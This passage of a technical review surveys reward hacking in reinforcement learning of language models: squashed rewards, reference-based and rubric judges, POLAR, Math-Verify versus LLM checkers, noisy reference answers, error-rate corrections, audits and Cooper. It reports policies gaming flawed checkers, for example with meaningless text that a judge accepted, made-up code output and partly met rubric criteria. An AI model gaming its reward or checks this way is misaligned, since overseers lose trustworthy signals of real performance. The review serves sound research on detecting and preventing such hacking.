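Fu and colleagues tried PAR with GRPO, but in their setting GRPO showed no reward hacking even with raw scores. PAR did slightly better late in training, which is weak evidence that squashing the scores helps in that setting.

The log-sigmoid result also complicates the explanation, because it shows that flattening the top of the curve is not enough by itself to prevent a decline. For large leads, the log-sigmoid flattens almost exactly as the sigmoid does, yet its policy lost about 25 points after its peak. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of two other differences between the methods. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so very bad responses receive large penalties, and the version tested is centred on a high reference score, the estimated 85th percentile, so it starts to flatten later.

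### A delay of about 1,000 samples

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in *Echo-N1* while training a chatbot for emotional conversation. Their reward model was a 72-billion-parameter version of WorldPM fine-tuned on preferences about empathy. The preferred answers in its training data were usually longer than the rejected ones, and the reward model learned to favour length.

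When the raw score was the reward, hacking began after about 3,000 samples. The reward rose sharply and the responses grew much longer. In a second run, the reward was the probability that the response beat a fixed, high-quality reference, and hacking began after about 4,000 samples. WorldPM scores one response at a time, so this probability was presumably the squashed difference between the two scores, as in PAR.

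The comparison couldn't remove the bias towards length, because the reference's length is fixed and a longer response can still raise its score relative to the reference. The team had seen WorldPM's hacking under both GRPO and its variant DAPO, which both compare responses within a group. If these runs used either algorithm, subtracting the reference's score can't explain the delay, and squashing is the likely cause. A stricter version, which gave a fixed reward for beating the reference regardless of the margin, delayed hacking further. The team appears to have made only one run per setting, so the exact figures could easily change in a repeat.

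### A scorer that reads both responses

A scorer that sees the reference can use its content, for example to notice that a response gets a fact wrong. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how much this helps. They gave 11 open language models pairs of responses that people had already compared, along with a reference that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in most cases. (VerifyRM reads a reference in mathematics, and rubric-based judges read a list of criteria instead.)

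With the team's best prompt, which included a reference, the judge models agreed with the human choice 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% for a similar prompt without one. Two older prompts that included a reference but gave little guidance on how to use it reached 74.0% and 74.8%. Weaker judges gained the most. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. This suggests that a reference can partly make up for a poor scorer, though here a stronger model had to supply it.

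Shi and colleagues then used these judgments in training. They first fine-tuned a model on 60,000 references written by DeepSeek-V3. For each prompt, the model wrote five responses and judged all ten pairs of them itself. They then trained it to prefer the best response to the worst, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a numerical reward.

Llama-3-8B scored 5.6 points higher on AlpacaEval and 4.9 points higher on Arena-Hard when the judge could read the reference than when it could not. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were 4.9 and 2.3 points. Training with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference data, gave similar results. But DPO used one fixed set of pairs, so the policy could not search for the judge's errors over thousands of updates. The experiment shows that references improve the training signal, but it does not show whether the improvement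 would last under long optimization.

For its main model, Echo-N1 replaced WorldPM with a language model that reads the conversation, the response and the reference, reasons in writing and chooses the better of the two. The reward then rose steadily, without the earlier spikes. This judge was less accurate than WorldPM on held-out comparisons, at 93.3% against 98.0% on familiar data and 69.0% against 78.3% on unfamiliar data, though its test was stricter because it had to choose correctly with the responses in both orders. The main run also included a second reward for sounding human, so the steadier training may not be due to the reference alone.

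A scorer that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first. To reduce this bias, *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) adds a penalty to the reward model's training whenever swapping the two responses fails to reverse the predicted difference in quality. The paper describes a released model whose training also gave a win-or-lose reward for beating a reference.

### Recognizing responses from the same source

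Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, developed the third approach, called POLAR. Its first stage needs no human labels. One language model writes two continuations of a text, a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>, and a different model writes a third, b. The reward model reads a<sub>1</sub> as the reference and learns to score a<sub>2</sub> above b:

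$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

It has to pick up whatever distinguishes one model's writing from another's, such as knowledge, style or reasoning. The 3.6 trillion tokens of text came from 184 language models and training checkpoints.

The second stage of POLAR's training uses 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people ranked. The best response becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst, which teaches it which differences people care about. During reinforcement learning, strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 supply the references, and POLAR gives higher rewards to responses it rates as closer to the reference.

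To find out what each part contributes, Dou and colleagues trained simpler reward models on the same human rankings. They used each to train InternLM3-8B with PPO and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks:

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| before RL | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| conventional, no reference | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| reads the reference, no first stage | 59.45 | 60.76 |
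| POLAR | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Giving the reward model the reference added 1.9 points at the smaller size and 1.0 at the larger. The first stage, which teaches POLAR to recognize sources, added another 3.2 and 2.4, so it accounts for most of POLAR's lead. The references alone don't explain the improvement, since fine-tuning the policy directly on them left its average at 56.44.

Dou and colleagues also included the reference in the prompt for existing reward models. Average accuracy in predicting human preferences fell from 66.7% to 64.5% for one model and from 72.4% to 70.6% for another. In reinforcement learning, the existing models consistently did better without the reference. They had never learned to use one, so developers can't expect an ordinary reward model to score more accurately just because its input includes a reference.

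Some of POLAR's gains may reflect style. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.6 to 37.0 on general tasks, which include AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but only from 67.6 to 72.2 on mathematics. Language models judge the responses on those two benchmarks and may give higher scores to ones that resemble GPT-4o's.

POLAR could be useful when human labels are scarce, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Dou and colleagues compare their 150,000 labelled examples with about 15 million for one competitor, WorldPM, and 40 million for another, Skywork-Reward-8B. In their appendix, however, they write that Skywork was trained on 80,000 pairs. If the appendix is right, POLAR used more labels than Skywork did. POLAR's first training stage also takes a lot of computation. For the larger model, it used 912 high-end GPUs for 175 hours.

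### Good responses that look different

Rewarding closeness to a reference can penalize a good response that takes another approach. Dou and colleagues publish POLAR's scores for six one-sentence summaries of the novel *Dune*, which were supposed to be short and witty. The last column adds the advantages that GRPO would give if these six formed a group:

| Response | POLAR score | GRPO advantage |
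|---|---|---|
| exact copy of the reference | 0.47 | +2.13 |
| original, witty and accurate | −6.92 | 0.00 |
| near-copy with false details | −7.71 | −0.22 |
| witty but too long | −8.43 | −0.43 |
| accurate but not witty | −8.65 | −0.49 |
| covers several books instead of the first | −10.36 | −0.99 |

The scores rank the summaries in a sensible order but space them badly. The good original summary scores 7.4 points below the copy and only 0.8 above a version with false details. GRPO would strongly reinforce the copy but not reinforce the original at all. A policy would rarely produce an exact copy, since it isn't given the reference, but a response with similar wording could have the same effect on its group.

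The same thing happens with the factual question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". A short correct answer worded differently from the reference scores −1.3. A correct answer that spells out the count scores −6.5, which is closer to a wrong answer's score of −9.5 than to the short answer's score.

Measures of surface similarity appear to work less well than a judge that reads the reference. Shi and colleagues also chose training pairs with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference, and Llama-3-8B then scored 56.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 73.1 when the judge read the reference. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) proposes a more selective comparison: a language model picks out important content and style features from the reference, and a program checks each response for them. This avoids a learned scorer's errors during training, but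 a good response that makes different points could still lose reward.

Shi and colleagues found that references substantially improved results on coding and mathematics for both Llama and Qwen. On creative tasks, the benefit was considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen.

### When the reference is mediocre

If the reward measures closeness to the reference, a response that is better than the reference may earn less than one that matches it. If the reward is instead win-or-lose, based on whether a response beats the reference, a group of responses gives a training signal only if it contains both wins and losses. A reference that is too easy or too hard to beat therefore provides little signal. With groups of eight, 99% of groups are mixed if the policy wins half the time, but only 34% are mixed if it wins 5% or 95% of the time.

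This may be why the Echo-N1 team chose mid-quality references for its main model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote responses graded from 1 to 5, and the team used those graded 3. It also discarded prompts on which the policy already reliably beat the reference.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of reference quality by repeating their training of Llama-3-8B with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval score, then the Arena-Hard score:

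| Source of references | After fine-tuning on them | Then judging without them | Or judging with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.9 / 42.2 | 67.5 / 53.8 | 73.1 / 58.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7 / 40.7 | 42.6 / 41.7 | 44.4 / 58.3 |

Weaker references lowered the final AlpacaEval score by 28.7 points, but 25.2 points of that difference had already appeared after fine-tuning, before any judging. On Arena-Hard, they made almost no difference to the final score. With weaker references, the benefit of showing the judge the reference fell from 5.6 to 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but rose from 4.9 to 16.6 on Arena-Hard. A cleaner test would start from the same fine-tuned model and change only the references the judge reads.

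Comparing a response with several references per prompt gives finer distinctions than a single win or loss. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generate a set of responses, called anchors, from a fixed reference policy and reward each new response for the number of anchors it beats. They compared this with using a judge's stated probability that the response beats a single reference. That probability is often close to 0 or 1 when the judge reasons before choosing, so it gives little information about how much better a response is.

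With an 8-billion-parameter judge, counting wins over anchors raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.8 to 39.4 and the score on a newer version of Arena-Hard from 7.8 to 11.0. Counting wins among the policy's own responses, without any reference, gave 38.7 and 9.0, so much of the improvement comes from replacing probabilities with win counts and not from the anchors. Adding more anchors helped by smaller and smaller amounts, and performance levelled off or declined slightly at 256. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because large sets contain many near-duplicates.

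Fixed anchors still can't measure further improvement once the policy beats all of them. *RankBuffer* (2026) adds some of the policy's own judged responses to the anchors during training, so the scale extends upwards as the policy improves. It performed almost as well as the strongest ranking method in its tests, with far fewer judgments. However, the new anchors are only as good as the judge's ranking of them. If the judge overrates long responses, they will become the new anchors, with no outside reference to reveal the mistake.

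## Errors in the answer check and ways to repair them

In mathematics, rewards can be checked against reference answers, but this check can also make errors. Rule-based programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Language models used as checkers recognize more correct answers but also accept more wrong ones, and the policy can learn to produce those wrong answers.

### Right answers that rules reject

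Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, compared Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based check from the company Hugging Face, with Qwen3-4B, a small language model acting as a judge. They used maths responses from VerifyBench, a benchmark that labels each response as right or wrong:

| | Math-Verify | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 345 of 549 (63%) | 543 of 549 (99%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 549 (3%) | 58 of 549 (11%) |
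| Accepted answers that were right | 345 of 360 (96%) | 543 of 601 (90%) |

Math-Verify is therefore reliable when it accepts an answer but not when it rejects one. Of the 738 responses it rejected, 204 (28%) were correct. Tao and colleagues found the same imbalance in the rules they tested for HERO.

The share of right answers that a rule-based check rejects depends on the questions and on the policy. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such checks on responses from a strong open model. Over 99% of the answers the checks accepted were right, but on difficult maths problems the checks accepted as few as 78% of the right answers. On general science questions, Math-Verify accepted only 47% of them. A rule can easily fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or 0.5π with 90° in a geometry problem. The checks also accepted a smaller share of right answers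 from stronger models, which solve harder problems with answers that are harder to compare, so the problem could grow as a policy improves.

False negatives usually do less damage in training than these figures suggest. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, two small models learned to add and subtract decimal numbers. Training with an exact check raised their accuracy from about 20% to 90%. When the researchers made the check reject correct answers in a common format, the models switched to another format and reached about the same accuracy a little later. They recovered even when the check rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to add repetitive words that caused the language detector to make errors.

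A policy can't find a way around a check that rejects every answer in some subject, so it learns nothing from that subject.

### A more accurate checker that failed in training

Huang and colleagues tried to recover the right answers that the rule rejected by using a hybrid check, in which a language model re-examines only the rejected responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared the best checkpoint of each run on six maths tests. Training with the rule alone raised average accuracy from 41.0% to 55.0%. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, not specially trained as a checker, raised it to 57.3% and lengthened training by about a quarter.

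More training didn't close this gap, so the false negatives here did more than delay learning. This may be because a policy learning decimal sums can avoid rejection by changing how it formats its answers, while the answer to a harder problem may have no natural form that the rule can parse.

The team then fine-tuned the same checker on labelled examples. Among responses that the rule had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the right answers instead of 49%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But it did worse as a source of reward. To monitor training, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an oracle, a more reliable stand-in for the truth, to judge responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned checker's reward rose sharply while the oracle's did not, and towards the end the oracle's reward fell steeply.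 The policy had learned to submit meaningless text that the checker accepted. Even the policy's best checkpoint reached only 55.6%. Rewards from the rule and from the checker without fine-tuning stayed close to the oracle's throughout training.

The untrained checker can still be fooled. In a separate test, it accepted an average of about 18% of deceptive answers across the six kinds in the main results, not much less than the trained checker's 22%. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the untrained checker's errors, so a stronger policy might find them.

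A third checker, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without writing reasoning first. It accepted fewer than 1% of the same deceptive answers, and in a training run its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's. A version with 0.5 billion parameters resisted deception equally well, so size does not explain the result. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more chances to influence the verdict. They recommend checkers like xVerify wherever rules are inadequate, though this recommendation rests on a single training run.

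### When false positives stop or reverse learning

The decimal-sum experiments help explain why some false positives do much more harm than others. In one setting, the check accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policies gave. Almost all responses then received the same reward, so the advantages vanished and accuracy levelled off well below 90%.

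In other settings, the check accepted any response that contained a particular word. Policies trained with the word "Certainly" learned to open with it but still did most of their arithmetic correctly, and their accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the policies learned to write computer code and make up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* explains the difference with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the feature would get from an exact check. In the example about Sam's dimes, an exact check gives the right answers A and B advantages of +1 and the wrong answers C and D advantages of −1. If a word appears in A, C and D, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33, so rewarding that word would favour wrong answers.

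The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. If the policy used a phrase often from the start, a negative conditional advantage usually led to collapse, while a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did any harm, much as Shang and colleagues' theory predicts for overrated responses that the policy seldom produces.

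The check's initial error rate is a poor predictor of the policies' final accuracy. When the researchers halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those above or only those below the right answer, the check made fewer errors at the start, but the policies ended up less accurate. This is probably because the check rewarded them for consistently overestimating or underestimating.

### Judges that work through a rubric

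For open-ended requests, the answer check may be a language model that judges each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response to that request. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such a check to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge considered met. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies judged the same responses.

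The team took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and all three members reject 13 of them, the share is 65%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
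| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, the policy had not really met most of the criteria it was newly credited with meeting. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical questions. The panel also consists of language models, but results on an outside benchmark, HealthBench, support its judgments. There, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

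Both judges wrongly credited responses that met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated or merely addressed the right topic. The weaker judge did so about seven times as often as the stronger one.

Consulting a panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that doesn't require a judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the policy is still learning to meet the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

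Even a reliable judge can't reward qualities that the rubric leaves out. When strong judges compared responses without a rubric, they preferred the original model's responses to those of the model trained with the stronger judge. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found errors in 372 (62%) of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs plain-language questions with database queries. In their experiments, five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on a corrected version.

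BIRD is notorious for its errors, so 62% is not a typical rate, but maths datasets have errors too. Zhu and Kang re-examined a published collection of maths answers labelled as wrong and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because the answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the dataset stored only one. Other answers matched the reference but were written in a form that the original check did not recognize.

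Trained with the remaining 12,769 wrong answers as references, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct references. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When only 10% of the references were wrong, it scored about 1.5 points lower.

The training reward did not reveal the problem. It was 149% higher with the wrong references than with correct ones, because the wrong references were mistakes the same model had made earlier and could easily repeat.

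### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a check errs, they can try to allow for this in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do so. Let ρ<sub>0</sub> be the probability that the check accepts a wrong answer and ρ<sub>1</sub> the probability that it rejects a right one. The paper assumes that errors occur at random and that ρ<sub>0</sub> + ρ<sub>1</sub> < 1.

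The *backward correction* changes the reward. If the check outputs v, which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{v - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

The *forward correction* instead multiplies each response's contribution to the update by a weight:

$$w = \begin{cases} \rho_1 & \text{if the check accepts} \\ \rho_1 - 1 & \text{if the check rejects} \end{cases}$$

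Suppose the check accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones:

| Verdict | Original reward | Backward correction | Forward weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | 1.29 | 0.2 |
| Reject | 0 | −0.14 | −0.8 |

Under the backward correction, a right answer earns 1.29 with 80% probability and −0.14 with 20% probability, for an average of 1. A wrong answer averages 0. The corrected rewards therefore match those of a perfect check on average, although any single reward may be wrong.

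Under the forward correction, the average weight is 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. Training makes wrong answers less likely, so right answers become more likely because the probabilities must add up to one. This version needs only ρ<sub>1</sub> and avoids dividing by a number that may be close to zero.

Neither correction has any effect in ordinary GRPO, because both only shift and scale the rewards, which leaves the advantages unchanged. If a check accepts two of four responses, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 with or without correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update, without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

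Random errors also need less correction than the formulas suggest, because they weaken the training signal without changing its direction. With the error rates above and no correction, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

To estimate ρ<sub>1</sub> during training, Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of the rejected responses to TinyV, a small language model trained to recheck such rejections. Suppose the rule accepts 400 responses and rejects 600. If TinyV rechecks 60 of the rejected responses and judges 10 of them correct, there are probably about 100 false negatives among all 600. The estimate of ρ<sub>1</sub> is then 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. This estimate will be too high if TinyV accepts wrong answers.

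The team trained four policies with real checks and measured average accuracy on six maths tests. "Appeals" counts overturned rejections as right answers, and the last column adds the forward correction:

| Policy | Before RL | Rule | Language-model judge | Appeals | Appeals + correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
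| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the plain rule. When policies were scored on whether any of eight attempts succeeded, it did better for only two of the four policies. The correction also changes how GRPO computes advantages, and that change alone could account for some of the gain. A fairer baseline would make the same change but use a fixed weight instead of the estimated error rate.

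In a further test, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The benefit was much larger in this test, even though the setting violates the method's assumptions.

Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates, but it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO when half the maths reference answers were wrong. On BIRD, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on corrected data.

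The likely reason is that a wrong reference answer makes the check err in the same way on every response to its question. The check always rejects the correct answer, so ρ<sub>1</sub> is 1 for that question and the method's basic condition fails. An error rate averaged over all questions doesn't show this failure, and no formula based on that average can recover the correct answer.

### Auditing some of the accepted answers

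Moya and colleagues prove that analyzing the training record alone cannot reveal false positives, because its prompts, responses and verdicts would be the same if every accepted answer were right. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer false positives without also losing right answers, so reliable improvement requires new information about which answers are right.

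Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses, which means finding out whether they are truly right. The policy then learns from the audits as follows:

1. Calculate the direction g in which ordinary training would change the policy's parameters to get more answers accepted.
2. Calculate the direction h that would make the false positives found in the audits more common.
3. Remove the part of h that lies along g, and call the remainder h<sub>⊥</sub>.
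4. Move the policy along g and, at the same time, against h<sub>⊥</sub>:

$$\text{change} = g - \lambda h_\perp, \qquad h_\perp = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. Because h<sub>⊥</sub> is perpendicular to g, the correction does not change how fast the acceptance rate is rising at that moment, so any probability it takes from false positives must go to correct answers.

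The main theorem says that false positives become rarer and right answers more common whenever

$$\lambda \lVert h_\perp \rVert^2 > g \cdot h$$

The right-hand side is how fast ordinary training makes false positives more common. Suppose the acceptance rate rises by 2 points per step because false positives gain 3 points and right answers lose 1. A correction that shifts 4 points per step from false positives to right answers makes false positives fall by 1 point and right answers rise by 3, so the acceptance rate still rises by 2.

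The theorem assumes that the audits cover every kind of false positive the policy produces and that the check never rejects a right answer. Math-Verify violates the second assumption. If a check rejects some right answers, the policy can stop producing them, so a fall in false positives no longer guarantees a rise in correctness.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mix of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the check would reject.

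After 20 rounds of plain GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right. Auditing every accepted response raised that figure to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The second result is more useful, because a developer who can audit everything could use the audits as the reward.

The task has one obvious kind of false positive, which even a few audits would reveal, but real checks can have many kinds, some of them rare. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers would also mean over 600,000 audits in a run as long as R1-Zero's, if the check accepted half of the responses. With that many audits, the auditor would have to be a slower and more reliable program or model instead of a person.

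A simpler way to use a trusted check is to substitute it for the flawed one at regular intervals. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using the exact check in one step out of ten mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off. In the run that collapsed, this only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse required the exact check in every second step. The policies usually kept the habit that the flawed check wrongly rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed check then accepted every answer and provided no learning signal, so further learning came from the trusted steps.

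### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Hong and colleagues' method, Cooper, keeps a learned scorer and updates it throughout training. The scorer, VerifyRM, takes the question, the reference answer and the response, and estimates the probability that the response is correct. To train it, the team collected 65,000 responses from 11 language models, labeled them with both Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B, and kept the 58,700 on which the two labels agreed.

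This filter removes most of the right answers that Math-Verify misses, which are the cases where a learned scorer is most useful. Even so, VerifyRM, with only 1.5 billion parameters, classified 89.4% of the VerifyBench responses correctly, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

Each training step in Cooper has two stages. In the first, the policy writes 16 responses to each question, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy as usual. In the second, VerifyRM learns from new pairs:

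1. Math-Verify checks the responses, and the program picks one of the accepted ones at random as the good example.
2. An assistant language model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer.
3. Math-Verify confirms that the new answer is wrong. If it isn't, the assistant tries again.
4. VerifyRM learns to score the good example above the rewritten one, using the Bradley-Terry loss. If a question yields no valid pair, VerifyRM skips it.

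The procedure uses Math-Verify mainly where that checker is reliable. It does not use the policy's own rejected responses as bad examples. Many of those labels would have been wrong, since 28% of the responses Math-Verify rejected on VerifyBench were correct.

Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 maths problems and averaged accuracy over five tests:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
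|---|---|---|
| before RL | 54.93 | 38.50 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| VerifyRM, frozen | 38.91 | 24.80 |
| Cooper | 58.02 | 42.69 |

With VerifyRM frozen, the Qwen policy improved until about step 120. Then the reward jumped to nearly 1 and accuracy fell sharply, ending 16 points below its starting level. Both models finished well below their starting accuracy, so this is reward hacking even under the strict definitions. VerifyRM, like xVerify, outputs a verdict without written reasoning, so leaving out the reasoning is not enough to protect a scorer from reward hacking.

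With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept improving. VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed at about 89.7% throughout the run, so retraining did not make it better at judging responses in general. Retraining seems to have corrected errors that this policy would otherwise have exploited, which a fixed benchmark does not measure.

The 19-point difference between Cooper and the frozen scorer is far too large to be chance. Cooper's lead over Math-Verify is only 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama. Cooper scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons on individual tests, but Hong and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and a different random seed could easily produce a difference of half a point. For problems that Math-Verify can handle, a developer would get most of the benefit from Math-Verify alone, without a scorer or an assistant model.

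### New examples from the current policy

Retraining also helps when the training set is small, because a small set misses most kinds of response that are rare at first. Suppose training makes one such kind account for 1 in 20 responses. A group of 16 responses then has a 56% chance of containing at least one, so examples become plentiful just when the reward model's errors about them start to matter.

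With ten passes through 10,000 questions, Cooper can also create up to 100,000 new pairs without human labels, more than VerifyRM's original training set. These pairs are not all independent, because each question can appear ten times.

The source of the pairs may matter as much as their number. Cooper's bad examples are artificial, like Feng and colleagues' arguments for given wrong answers, but each of Cooper's is a rewrite of a good response to the same question. The two responses should be similar in style and length, so VerifyRM has to rely on the answer to distinguish them.

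However, the method covers the policy's new mistakes only indirectly. If the policy produces a wrong response that VerifyRM overrates, that response never becomes a bad example, because every bad example starts from a response that Math-Verify accepted. If the policy gives only such wrong responses to a question, the question yields no pair. Cooper's results suggest that this indirect training was enough for these two small policies over ten passes, but a stronger policy might find errors in VerifyRM that the rewritten examples don't correct.

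Hong and colleagues' experiments also don't show whether the new examples prevented the collapse. Continuing to train VerifyRM on its original 58,700 responses would test this. If that also prevented the collapse, the benefit would come from changing the scorer often enough that the policy can't learn to exploit one of its errors. If the collapse returned, the new examples would be the likely cause of Cooper's stability.

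Cooper also needs an answer check that rarely accepts wrong answers. In a subject without one, some of its good examples would be wrong answers that the check had accepted, and retraining would teach the reward model to score such answers highly.
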